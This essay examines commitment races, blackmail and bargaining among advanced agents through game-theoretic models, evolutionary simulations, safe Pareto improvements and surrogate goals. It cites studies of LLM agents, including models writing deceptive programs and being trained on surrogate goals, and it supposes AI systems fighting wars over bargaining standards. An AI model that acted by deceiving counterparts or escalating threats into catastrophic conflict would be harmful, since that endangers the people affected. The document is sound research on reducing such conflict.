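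Most attempts to define extortion compare the outcome with a default, such as what each side would have done if it were pursuing its own interests. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example where this can be awkward. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if an egoist would by default walk past, even though most people benefit from the law and think it legitimate.

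Agents might instead converge on a compromise rather than on "no threats". The person who described the five pairs of programs guessed, without much confidence, that two highly advanced agents would settle somewhere in the middle. If only one of them could blackmail the other, that might mean the half-and-half compromise described earlier. He disliked this conclusion but could not rule it out. "No threats" may be the more obvious choice to a target, but a threatener can reasonably object that it gives the target everything.

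### Inherited defences

Kokotajlo hopes that real agents will not be the pure consequentialists who do so badly in commitment races. He thinks neither animals nor artificial agents start out that way unless someone deliberately builds them to. Real agents have probably acquired defences against exploitation, some learned and some evolved, such as the anger that drives revenge. Cultures have also developed ideas of fairness that people with different interests can use without rewarding exploiters, and we can study history to see how well these have worked.

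Such defences weaken the incentive to commit to threats. A threatener who expects to meet consequentialists has a strong reason to commit to exploiting them. If many of the agents it meets have defences, that commitment will waste resources and start fights, and may lead others to join forces against the threatener before it has done anything. Kokotajlo also thinks that agents who understand commitment races will tend to move away from consequentialism.

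Evolution and culture can also equip threateners, so the argument depends on which traits have become more common or more effective. Dai is much less impressed by the human record. He points out that people give in to threats of hell, film heroes regularly give in to villains, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. Artificial agents that learn from people, or leave such decisions to them, may be no better at resisting threats.

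Kokotajlo answered that society mostly works anyway. Most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Governments have a much more benign version of their own, which is to jail people who don't pay their taxes. This is a good reply about how much harm threats do, but it relies on a powerful third party to suppress them, and the families in his example would still pay.

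Dai doubts that exploitation would stay so mild. Today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive to work for them and can't make them so unhappy that they rebel. An exploiter of a future civilisation could instead demand that it build a superintelligence loyal to the exploiter and hand over control. Kokotajlo accepted that there were important differences like this. He thinks the symmetry breakers probably favour fairness and cooperation, but he is far from confident that together they are strong enough to eliminate the problem. DiGiovanni shares that doubt, although he thinks unconditional commitments to do harm will be rare, because only an agent with rather extreme values and little to lose would want to make one.

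### Will advanced agents reason alike?

Yudkowsky has a more general reason for optimism. He invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks we should be just as suspicious of the idea that they would get stuck in a commitment race. He is especially suspicious of reasoning that concludes that the agent with less computing power gets $9 of the $10.

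DiGiovanni thinks the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is misleading. In that game, both agents want to reach mutual cooperation, and more capable agents should find this easier. They don't need to follow a logical decision theory, since agents that follow causal decision theory can use programs like Tennenholtz's. In bargaining, the agents disagree about which outcome to reach. The problem each one faces depends on what the other does, and the other may be growing more capable too.

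DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents will all converge on one policy. Competition might still make them converge if it eliminated agents with the wrong decision theory. Soares has argued that agents who follow logical decision theories will profit more than others. He imagines two people who know that a market will offer them one of two deals with equal probability. One deal gives the first person $1,000,000 and costs the second $1, and the other does the reverse. If both accept whichever deal is offered, each expects to gain $499,999.50. But once they know which deal it is, the person who would lose $1 has no selfish reason to agree.

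DiGiovanni replies that a causal agent could commit in advance to accepting either deal. If it instead adopts a logical decision theory only after seeing the deal, its decision isn't necessarily linked to the other person's. He also cites work by Bell and colleagues on a type of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Under some assumptions, such a system can settle only on policies that it would still endorse given that it had adopted them. In Newcomb's Problem, this means taking both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends.

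DiGiovanni thinks competition favours agents whose visible dispositions lead others to treat them well, but not agents who stick to a fair demand when nobody could have seen the commitment in time. A reader objected that a causal agent would gain so much by committing to act like a logical decision theorist that it would end up bargaining like one. DiGiovanni answered that bargaining problems would remain even if everyone did this, because agents who follow the same theory can still make incompatible demands.

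The reader then suggested that agents wouldn't need such close links between their decisions. An agent might moderate its demands because it had read the other agent's source code and seen that the other would reject high ones. DiGiovanni pointed out that an agent committed to a high demand could hope for the same reaction, since its opponent could read its code, see that it would reject anything less, and ask for correspondingly little.

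Another difficulty is that agents may face high-stakes bargains long before they reach their full capability. DiGiovanni thinks commitment races are subtle, and that skill at other problems does not guarantee skill at this one. People might also make bad decisions about commitments and build those decisions into early AI systems. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

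Soto, replying to readers of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, says it begs the question to suppose that advanced agents could find the correct decision theory and use it to choose the best equilibrium. Agents may disagree about which equilibrium is best, and he sees no objective standard for choosing between decision theories, so they can't use a decision theory to decide which one is correct. He still thinks it very likely that most deliberation will be fairly safe, because of the values and rules of thumb that agents happen to have.

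Even complete agreement among advanced agents would not necessarily help the mayor. If they all reasoned that a target should give in to a threatener who had already bound himself, they would prevent threats from being carried out just as reliably as if they all reasoned that nobody should make threats, but the mayor would pay the boss every time.

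## How does the answer depend on how many of each kind there are?

If agents don't all reason alike, the mayor has to plan for a mixture of bosses, and the boss for a mixture of mayors. Suppose everyone's policy is visible and each mayor faces one boss, drawn at random. A share *c* of bosses are unconditional. The rest are responsive, so they threaten only mayors who would pay.

| Mayor's policy | Facing a responsive boss | Facing an unconditional boss | Average |
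|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives in | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Discriminating refuser | 0 | −10 | −10*c* |
| Always-refuser | 0 | −100 | −100*c* |

Always refusing is better than always giving in when *c* is below 10%. In general, the limit is the loss from complying divided by the loss threatened. If the mayor would lose 12 from publication instead of 100, the limit would rise to five unconditional bosses in six. If she would still lose 100 from publication but only 1 from complying, instead of 10, the limit would fall to 1%. Small demands backed by large threats are therefore the hardest to refuse on principle.

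The discriminating refuser does at least as well as the other two at every value of *c*. If 5% of bosses are unconditional, she loses 0.5 on average, while an always-refuser loses 5. This comparison treats *c* as fixed, but bosses have their own reasons for binding themselves or not.

### What a boss gains by binding himself

Let *y* be the share of mayors who always give in, *s* the share of discriminating refusers and *r* the share of always-refusers. A responsive boss earns 20*y* on average, because he collects from mayors who always give in and leaves the others alone. An unconditional boss also collects from discriminating refusers, but he loses 1 whenever he meets an always-refuser, so he earns 20(*y* + *s*) − *r*. He gains by binding himself only if 20*s* is greater than *r*.

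| Always give in | Discriminate | Always refuse | Responsive boss earns | Unconditional boss earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 6 | 5.3 |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0% | 4% | 96% | 0 | −0.16 |

Mayors who always give in make blackmail profitable, but they give a boss no reason to bind himself, since they would pay him anyway. Discriminating refusers do give him a reason, and it takes 20 always-refusers to cancel the effect of one discriminating refuser. But if publishing cost the boss 200, he would gain by binding himself only if discriminating refusers outnumbered always-refusers by more than ten to one.

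### The targets' collective problem

A single mayor among many hardly affects how many bosses bind themselves, so she saves 90*c* on average by discriminating instead of always refusing. But if every mayor discriminates, every boss gains by binding himself, and once all the bosses have done so, each mayor loses 10, the same as if she had always given in. If every mayor always refuses, no boss gains by binding himself, and mayors lose nothing once the bosses are all responsive.

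Some bosses may be unconditional whatever mayors do, like the one who had himself hypnotised to frighten a rival gang. Suppose 4% of bosses are like this. If all mayors refuse, they lose 4 each on average. If all mayors discriminate, they lose 10 each, because the other 96% of bosses then bind themselves too. Mayors choosing as a group should therefore always refuse if fewer than 10% of bosses would be unconditional anyway. A mayor choosing alone does better by discriminating if there are any unconditional bosses.

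Timing makes the problem worse because a boss who has already bound himself can't undo his commitment when mayors become firmer, so *c* falls only as new bosses replace old ones. The first mayors to refuse have their secrets published, and later mayors get most of the benefit.

Even a population of always-refusers may not last. When every boss is responsive, discriminating refusers and always-refusers do equally well, so nothing keeps discriminating refusers rare. If a few bosses bind themselves by mistake, discriminating refusers do better and become more common. Once more than one refuser in 21 discriminates, binding becomes profitable, so more bosses bind themselves, which gives more mayors a reason to discriminate. The change doesn't reverse in the same way, because a lone always-refuser among unconditional bosses loses 100 while everyone else loses 10.

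### Threats against one target and threats against many

The collective problem arises because one boss's commitment covers many mayors. If he instead decides separately whether to commit to threatening each mayor, and predicts her response first, always refusing protects her whatever the other mayors do, as logical decision theorists argue.

*Blackmail, continued*, a post about threats against whole groups, gives the example of American prosecutors who pile up charges so that defendants will plead guilty to a lesser one. To keep the threat believable, prosecutors occasionally need to take someone who rejects the offer to trial and get him a ridiculous sentence. A defendant who announces that he will reject such offers is volunteering for that trial. The post accepts that if everyone were updateless, everyone should refuse and nobody would make the threats. Since most people aren't, it concludes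 that even a perfectly updateless agent must sometimes give in.

Making an example of someone also changes the threatener's payoffs. Publishing one mayor's secrets lowers the boss's payoff by 1, but he comes out ahead if it raises another mayor's chance of paying by more than 5 percentage points. He would then want to publish after a refusal, so his demand would be closer to a warning than a threat.

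Readers of the post discussed whether updateless agents could escape blackmail by making themselves recognisable. One thought that ten of them among 1,000 ordinary agents would still be vulnerable, and another replied that the proportions don't matter if blackmailers can tell who is who. But the other targets also have to know that the blackmailer can tell. Otherwise they may see him spare a refuser and start refusing too, hoping to be spared. A boss who can't tell mayors apart will threaten all of them as long as more than one in 21 would pay, so to a mayor who always refuses, he is no different from an unconditional boss.

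Refusals protect other targets more when the threatener can punish only a few people. One reader recalled estimates that more than 90% of American criminal cases end in plea bargains, and argued that the courts could not handle ten or twenty times as many trials. If all defendants refused to plead, they could therefore overwhelm the system, although each would still be tempted to take a good offer. The boss in the mayor's case has no such limit, because he loses 1 from each publication however many mayors refuse. Another reader suggested that targets should pay whoever would lose least by refusing. That works well if a few refusals are enough, but in the mayors' case more than 20 out of every 21 must refuse.

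### Obstinate and responsive bargainers

*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen 1997) studies a similar mixture in bargaining over a sum of money. It assumes that bargainers can recognise each other's strategies and that more successful strategies spread. Obstinate agents demand a fixed share whoever they meet, while sophisticated agents adapt to what they expect the other to demand. When the size of the sum is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and every bargain ends in an equal split. When the size is uncertain enough, sophisticated agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some bargains end in conflict.

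Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, give the condition for stability in the version without uncertainty. More than half of the population must be obstinate agents who demand exactly half of the sum, and the rest must be responsive agents, who take whatever an obstinate opponent leaves and split equally with each other. The limit is half of the population because a newcomer who demands everything gets it from responsive agents and gets nothing from obstinate ones, while everyone else gets half of the sum in every bargain. The newcomer therefore does better only if more than half of the agents he meets are responsive.

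The newcomer's position is much like that of a boss deciding whether to bind himself. Responsive agents correspond to discriminating refusers, and fair obstinate agents to always-refusers. But it takes many more refusers to deter the boss, because he loses only 1 if his threat fails and hopes to gain 20. If the newcomer's demand fails, he loses the half of the sum he could have had by being fair.

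Refusers also lose less in the bargaining model than the mayor does. A fair agent who rejects a demand for everything loses nothing, because accepting would also have left him with nothing, while the mayor loses an extra 90 by refusing.

Dawid and Dermietzel simulated a population of 100 agents who bargained in random pairs for 50,000 periods. Agents occasionally imitated others who were doing well, but about one time in a hundred they adopted a random strategy instead. When every strategy was obstinate, the equal split quickly became and remained the norm. When the simulation also allowed responsive strategies, the norm repeatedly broke down.

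In one run, the norm held for more than 20,000 periods. By then, responsive agents had become common, partly by chance. This did no visible harm because they split equally with fair agents and one another. Then a few agents began demanding everything. They profited so much from responsive opponents that others copied them, and the fair and responsive agents died out. The greedy agents then met only each other, and average earnings fell close to zero. The norm took almost 10,000 periods to recover.

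Agents earned much more when they could choose whom to imitate from a larger group, because their periods of disagreement after a breakdown were shorter. In one set of runs, agents who copied the best of five randomly chosen agents earned 0.297 on average, out of a possible 0.5, while those who copied the best of all 100 earned 0.46.

The mayors could suffer a breakdown much like the one in the simulation, but they would not recover in the same way. Greedy agents in the simulation ruin each other because they all belong to one population, whereas bosses blackmail only mayors. After driving out the always-refusers, the bosses would meet discriminating refusers who paid them every time, so their success would not lead to their decline.

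A small payoff penalty for flexibility might prevent the breakdown. Abreu and Sethi, in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, assume that rational players bear a penalty for their more sophisticated behaviour. In their working paper of the same title, a stable population must contain some inflexible players, however small the penalty is. Stable outcomes still range from immediate agreement to the loss of almost the whole surplus.

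For the mayors, such a cost would favour always refusing. If a discriminating refuser has to spend 0.9 to find out whether a boss is really unconditional, always refusing is better whenever fewer than 1% of bosses are unconditional. A few bosses who bind themselves by mistake would then no longer cause discriminating refusers to spread.

### Which side adapts faster

Bosses and mayors may also change their policies at different speeds. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma between players from two separate populations. An extortionate strategy secures more than an equal share of the gains from cooperation. Such strategies can prevail in the population that evolves more slowly, because the faster one adapts to them.

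The effect applies only partly to the mayors. Suppose half of the bosses are unconditional, 96% of mayors always refuse, and 4% discriminate. If bosses adapt faster, binding themselves loses them 0.16 on average, so new bosses stay responsive. If mayors adapt faster, discriminating spreads while many bosses are still unconditional, and binding soon becomes profitable. Being slow therefore helps the mayors if nearly all of them already refuse. If half of them discriminated, the bosses would gain by binding themselves however slowly the mayors changed.

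*Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) also separates the two roles, with one population making offers and another accepting or rejecting them. Players respond to their partner's past behaviour. When the interaction is short, fairness survives if both sides comply with that behaviour. Beyond a critical length, fairness depends on compliant offerers meeting accepters who are simply fair. This gives some support to firmness on the receiving side, although someone who rejects an unfair offer loses much less than someone whose secrets are published.

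In related experiments, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had large language models write programs that played against each other, and each side could read the other's program. The models wrote cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising programs, and the experiments compared how well these did in evolving populations. The policies were visible, as in the mayor's case, but the games tested cooperation in social dilemmas rather than resistance to threats.

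One of the experimental prompts in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) instructs an agent never to give in to threats that are weak or not credible, and always to give in to highly effective ones. This agent resembles a discriminating refuser, except that it would also give in to a responsive threatener who had committed himself to carrying out his threat, because that threat is credible. A large population of such agents would make threats profitable even for people who threatened only those likely to give in.

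### When nobody can tell who is inflexible

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, drop the assumption that policies are visible. Two players divide a sum that is worth less to them the longer they wait. Each may be an inflexible type who insists on a fixed share, and these shares add up to more than the whole sum. Flexible players can pretend to be inflexible, so each side holds out in the hope that the other will concede.

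The longer a player holds out, the more likely he seems to be inflexible. In equilibrium, each side concedes at a steady rate that leaves a flexible opponent just willing to wait, and both sides must become certain of each other's inflexibility at the same moment. A player who would take longer to convince the other must therefore sometimes concede at the start. Suppose the players are equally patient and make equal demands, but one has a 10% chance of being inflexible and the other a 1% chance. The second player then concedes at once with probability 90%.

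If the two players are equally likely to be inflexible, neither concedes at once. When both demand 60%, a flexible player expects only 40%, the same as he would get by conceding immediately, and delay wastes at least a fifth of the sum being divided, on average. As inflexible types become rare on both sides, the waste disappears, provided there are enough different inflexible types for flexible players to imitate. The more patient player then gets the larger share.

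Abreu and Gul contrast this with Myerson's result for cases where only one side might be inflexible. If the players can make offers frequently, the other side gives in almost immediately, however small the chance of inflexibility. One unconditional boss in a thousand would hardly matter to the mayor if policies were visible, but he could matter a great deal if they were hidden, because every flexible boss could imitate him.

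The model doesn't fit blackmail perfectly, because the mayor loses nothing while the boss waits for his money. It fits better if the boss does the harm gradually. Suppose he releases one document a week for up to 100 weeks, and each release lowers the mayor's payoff by 1 and his own by 0.01. He stops if she pays or he gives up.

She loses 1 for each week she waits and saves 10 if he gives up, so a flexible boss has to give up at a rate of 10% a week to keep her willing to wait. He loses only 0.01 a week and gains 20 if she pays, so she needs to concede at a rate of only 0.05% a week to keep him waiting. If each starts with a 1% chance of being inflexible, he can convince her that he is inflexible in about 46 weeks, while she would need far longer than the documents last to convince him that she is. By Abreu and Gul's reasoning, she therefore pays at once about 99% of the time. She would have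 to start with about a 98% chance of being an always-refuser to be as strong as he is.

Threatening several mayors at once may not strengthen a boss's position further, even though backing down in one case would ruin him in the others. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, find that linking negotiations in this way can leave a bargainer worse off. Their central player negotiates with two opponents and is either inflexible towards both or flexible towards both, and everyone sees any concession. She never does better than in two separate negotiations. She does worse if her chance of being inflexible lies between her opponents' chances, and the opponent less likely to be inflexible gains.

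Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser also cite Embrey and colleagues' laboratory test of Abreu and Gul's model. Participants responded to the possibility of obstinate opponents, but they made more aggressive demands and spent longer in conflict than the model predicts. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser take this as a reason not to assume that inflexible bargainers are rare.

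## If both sides are committed, can the damage be limited?

Suppose the mayor keeps her appointment with the hypnotist and the boss makes his demand. She refuses, he publishes, and she ends up with −100 and he with −1. Either would gladly call it off, but because both were hypnotized, neither can.

The two AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* that punish bullying end up in the same position. As an invented example of how far apart their standards can be, suppose A and B are dividing a resource, and either could get up to 100. B can have all 100 as long as A takes no more than 50, but B loses two units for every unit A takes beyond 50. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives A 50 and B 100. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each the same fraction of its maximum, gives both about 67. If A follows the second standard and B the first, A demands 67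 and B demands 100. Each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war, although each would have done better by accepting the other's standard than by fighting.

### The same quarrel without the war

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. It reduces the damage from a clash without settling who should give way. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the idea with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. Both commissions will raise an army, because a country without one is open to invasion, and will then either demand the desert or yield it.

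| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The parliaments can't predict whether this will happen, but they can give their commissions new instructions:

1. Don't raise an army. Send only the country's leader to make any demand. If both leaders demand the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1.
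2. Treat that outcome as if it were worth −3, as the war would have been. The parliaments could pay the commissions accordingly.
3. Follow these instructions only if the other parliament has given the same ones. Otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

The commissions now face the same table as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will make the same choices. If Bobbesia would have yielded, it still yields. If both would have demanded the desert, they still do, but each country gets 1 instead of −3. The parliaments don't need to know how likely a war was. If each commission would have demanded the desert one time in four, for example, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

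Sometimes there is no harmless copy of the conflict to play instead. For such cases, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses token games, in which players commit to doing something real for each possible result of a mock game and then choose their moves in it. In the paper's version of chicken, a crash leaves both drivers with −9. By agreeing on side payments and on some moves that neither would normally make, the drivers can shift every payoff halfway towards 5, so a crash leaves them with −2 each.

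A token game without payments can't help the boss and the mayor. "Blackmail and payment" and "no threat" must both stay as they are, because neither can be made better for one side without hurting the other. The token game must also preserve the relative sizes of each player's gains and losses, so fixing two of the mayor's payoffs at −10 and 0 keeps the third at −100. The parliaments avoided this constraint by having their commissions act on values that differed from the parliaments' own, and the mayor can do something similar.

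### Threatening something harmless

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will be aimed at it instead of at what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice comes to care intensely that no platinum sphere 42.82 cm across should exist. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere. She may still hand over her money, but she will survive if she refuses.

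The mayor could ask her hypnotist to make her dread the boss burning his own money as much as she dreads publication. Suppose he would have to burn an amount worth 0.9 to him, slightly less than he would lose by publishing. The table gives the mayor's payoffs according to her values before hypnosis.

| | Mayor gives in | Mayor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Boss threatens to publish | 20, −10 | −1, −100 |
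| Boss threatens to burn money | 20, −10 | −0.9, 0 |

If she responds to both threats the same way, the boss does slightly better by threatening to burn money. A clash then costs her nothing, but she still loses 10 whenever she pays.

He will accept the substitute only if he believes that her dread is real. A mayor who was pretending would always refuse, since burnt money does her no harm, and he would go back to threatening publication. His commitment must also allow the change. If the suggestion on election night was to publish and do nothing else, her offer comes too late.

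Whether threats become more attractive depends on how much the boss has to burn. If he has to burn 0.9, he gains by threatening when the chance of payment is above 4.3%, compared with 4.8% before. If he had to burn only 0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, and the mayor would receive many more threats. If he had to burn 2, he would rather threaten to publish. Baumann wants surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive. He worries that if they made threats less attractive, threateners might punish people for adopting them by harming what those people originally cared about.

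Neutrality is hard to achieve when threateners know things that their targets don't. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) studies threateners who alone know what carrying out each threat would cost them. Suppose publishing costs some bosses 1 and others 5, and the mayor can't tell which kind she faces. If the substitute costs 0.9, the bosses with a cost of 5 need only a 4.3% chance of payment to make a threat worthwhile, down from 20%. If the substitute costs 4.9, the bosses with a cost of 1 will go on threatening to publish. No single cost for the substitute attracts all the bosses without making threats more attractive to some of them.

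*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* describes an attempt to give language models a surrogate goal of this kind. Each of 101 test scenarios pairs an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money, and the model is supposed to respond to both in the same way. Training the model on examples worked much better than explaining the goal to it, and so did a method with three separate prompts. The first prompt detects a threat to burn money, the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third asks for a response to the rewritten version. Because the third prompt doesn't reveal that the original threat was harmless, the model has no reason to treat it less seriously. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

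### Would each side choose it?

An arrangement can make both sides better off and still fail because one side refuses to join. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni considers why a side might refuse. One worry is that the other side may bargain harder if a clash would be less damaging.

Suppose 30% of bosses are unconditional. A mayor who discriminates between them and other bosses loses 3 on average, while one who always refuses loses 30, so she should discriminate. But if she expects the unconditional bosses to burn money instead of publishing, she loses nothing by always refusing. Those bosses would then lose 0.9 when they could have collected 20, so they would do better to announce beforehand that they will accept no substitute for publishing. Similarly, if bandits agreed to rob caravans unarmed, merchants would soon tell their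 drivers to resist, and the bandits would take up their weapons again.

To keep the boss willing to accept the substitute, the mayor has to choose her policy as if her secrets were still at risk. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires her to treat a boss the same way whether or not he accepts the substitute. A mayor who always refuses because she hopes most bosses will accept it can meet this condition. Foreknowledge independence also requires her policy to be the one she would have chosen if she had known beforehand that this boss would not accept. It is still unclear which condition the boss would insist on. Either way, the mayor would be wise to acquire her dread of burnt money before choosing her policy, because she would then have something to lose when she chooses it.

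*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows when agents would each choose such an arrangement. The agents submit programs that can read each other. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program as its default. When two renegotiation programs meet, they compute what their defaults would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. As long as nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate, adding this step can't make the player worse off.

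The two programs might still insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of fallbacks, which can depend on the other program. They argue that each side can safely include fallbacks that give the other no more than its worst efficient outcome, the worst it could get without any waste. If both do this, each is guaranteed at least its own worst efficient outcome.

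For the boss, this is 0, which he gets by leaving the mayor alone. For the mayor, it is −10, which she gets by paying. When their defaults clash, she will accept any fallback that gives him 0 and costs her no more than 10, and he will accept any that costs her 10 and gives him at least 0. The only outcome both will accept is 0 for him and −10 for her, which they could reach by having the mayor burn the money he demanded. Each does as badly as if they had given way completely, but both do better than if he had published.

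This guarantee weakens deterrence. The boss used to lose 1 by threatening an always-refuser. Now he loses nothing, so he gains by threatening whenever there is any chance of being paid. DiGiovanni acknowledges a similar problem with the published program, which offers its fallback so freely that it encourages exploitation. The proposed remedy is to offer the fallback only to those who don't bargain harder because of it, but DiGiovanni hasn't yet formally confirmed that this works. The published results also assume that the two sides choose their programs independently. A boss who sends out a video to influence the mayor's choice violates that assumption, although unpublished work suggests that the main argument may hold without it.

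The agenda predicts that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but says that the systems or their developers could rule these improvements out by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI from changing the AI's own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test current models for commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to persuade AI companies to keep them available.

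All these arrangements have to be in place before the clash, and both sides have to take part. Even a surrogate goal, which requires only the mayor to change her values, fails if the boss ignores it. The arrangements also don't determine which side has priority. A mayor who would have paid still pays, and the country that would have yielded the desert still yields it.

### Taking a commitment back

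The Boomerang protocol is meant to prevent clashes by delaying when commitments become binding. Everyone publishes their commitments in a shared registry and can withdraw them until a fixed period has passed. Shortly before its deadline, each side submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and reveals it afterwards. The side with the later deadline can make its decision depend on the other side's. Anyone who learns a sealed decision too soon can cancel the commitment, so neither side can use its decision to put early pressure on the other.

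Suppose the boss registers his commitment on Monday, and the mayor registers hers on Tuesday before hearing about his. The boss decides to keep his, and the mayor decides to withdraw hers if he does. She then pays him, and her secrets stay private. If she had registered first, he would have been the one with reason to withdraw. The protocol avoids a clash by giving both sides reason to expect the later one to yield, but the later side can still stand firm in the hope of frightening the other. The protocol also fails if people commit outside the registry, for example by going to a hypnotist who offers instant, irrevocable suggestions.

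An optional rule lets the first side make its decision depend on a later offer. In one example, a driver in a game of chicken would lose 20 by swerving. He offers instead to stop, declare the other driver the winner and pay him 1. The first driver then loses only 1, and the other gets 11 instead of 10.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes proportionate punishments. Two agents each claim a share of a pie without seeing the other's claim. If the claims overlap, each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it had left for them, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its claim.

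| Each side claims | Each side ends up with |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |

The extra half point discourages greed. Without it, an agent would lose nothing by claiming 70% in the hope of meeting someone who wanted only 30%.

On 13 April 2025, the essay's author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. Three days later, the author reported the possibly fatal flaw described earlier, the exception that rewards haste. The author still claimed that the rule could stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster. But the boss and the mayor have a large overlap, because each claims all of the money. The rule leaves both sides with nothing if each claims two-thirds of the pie or more.
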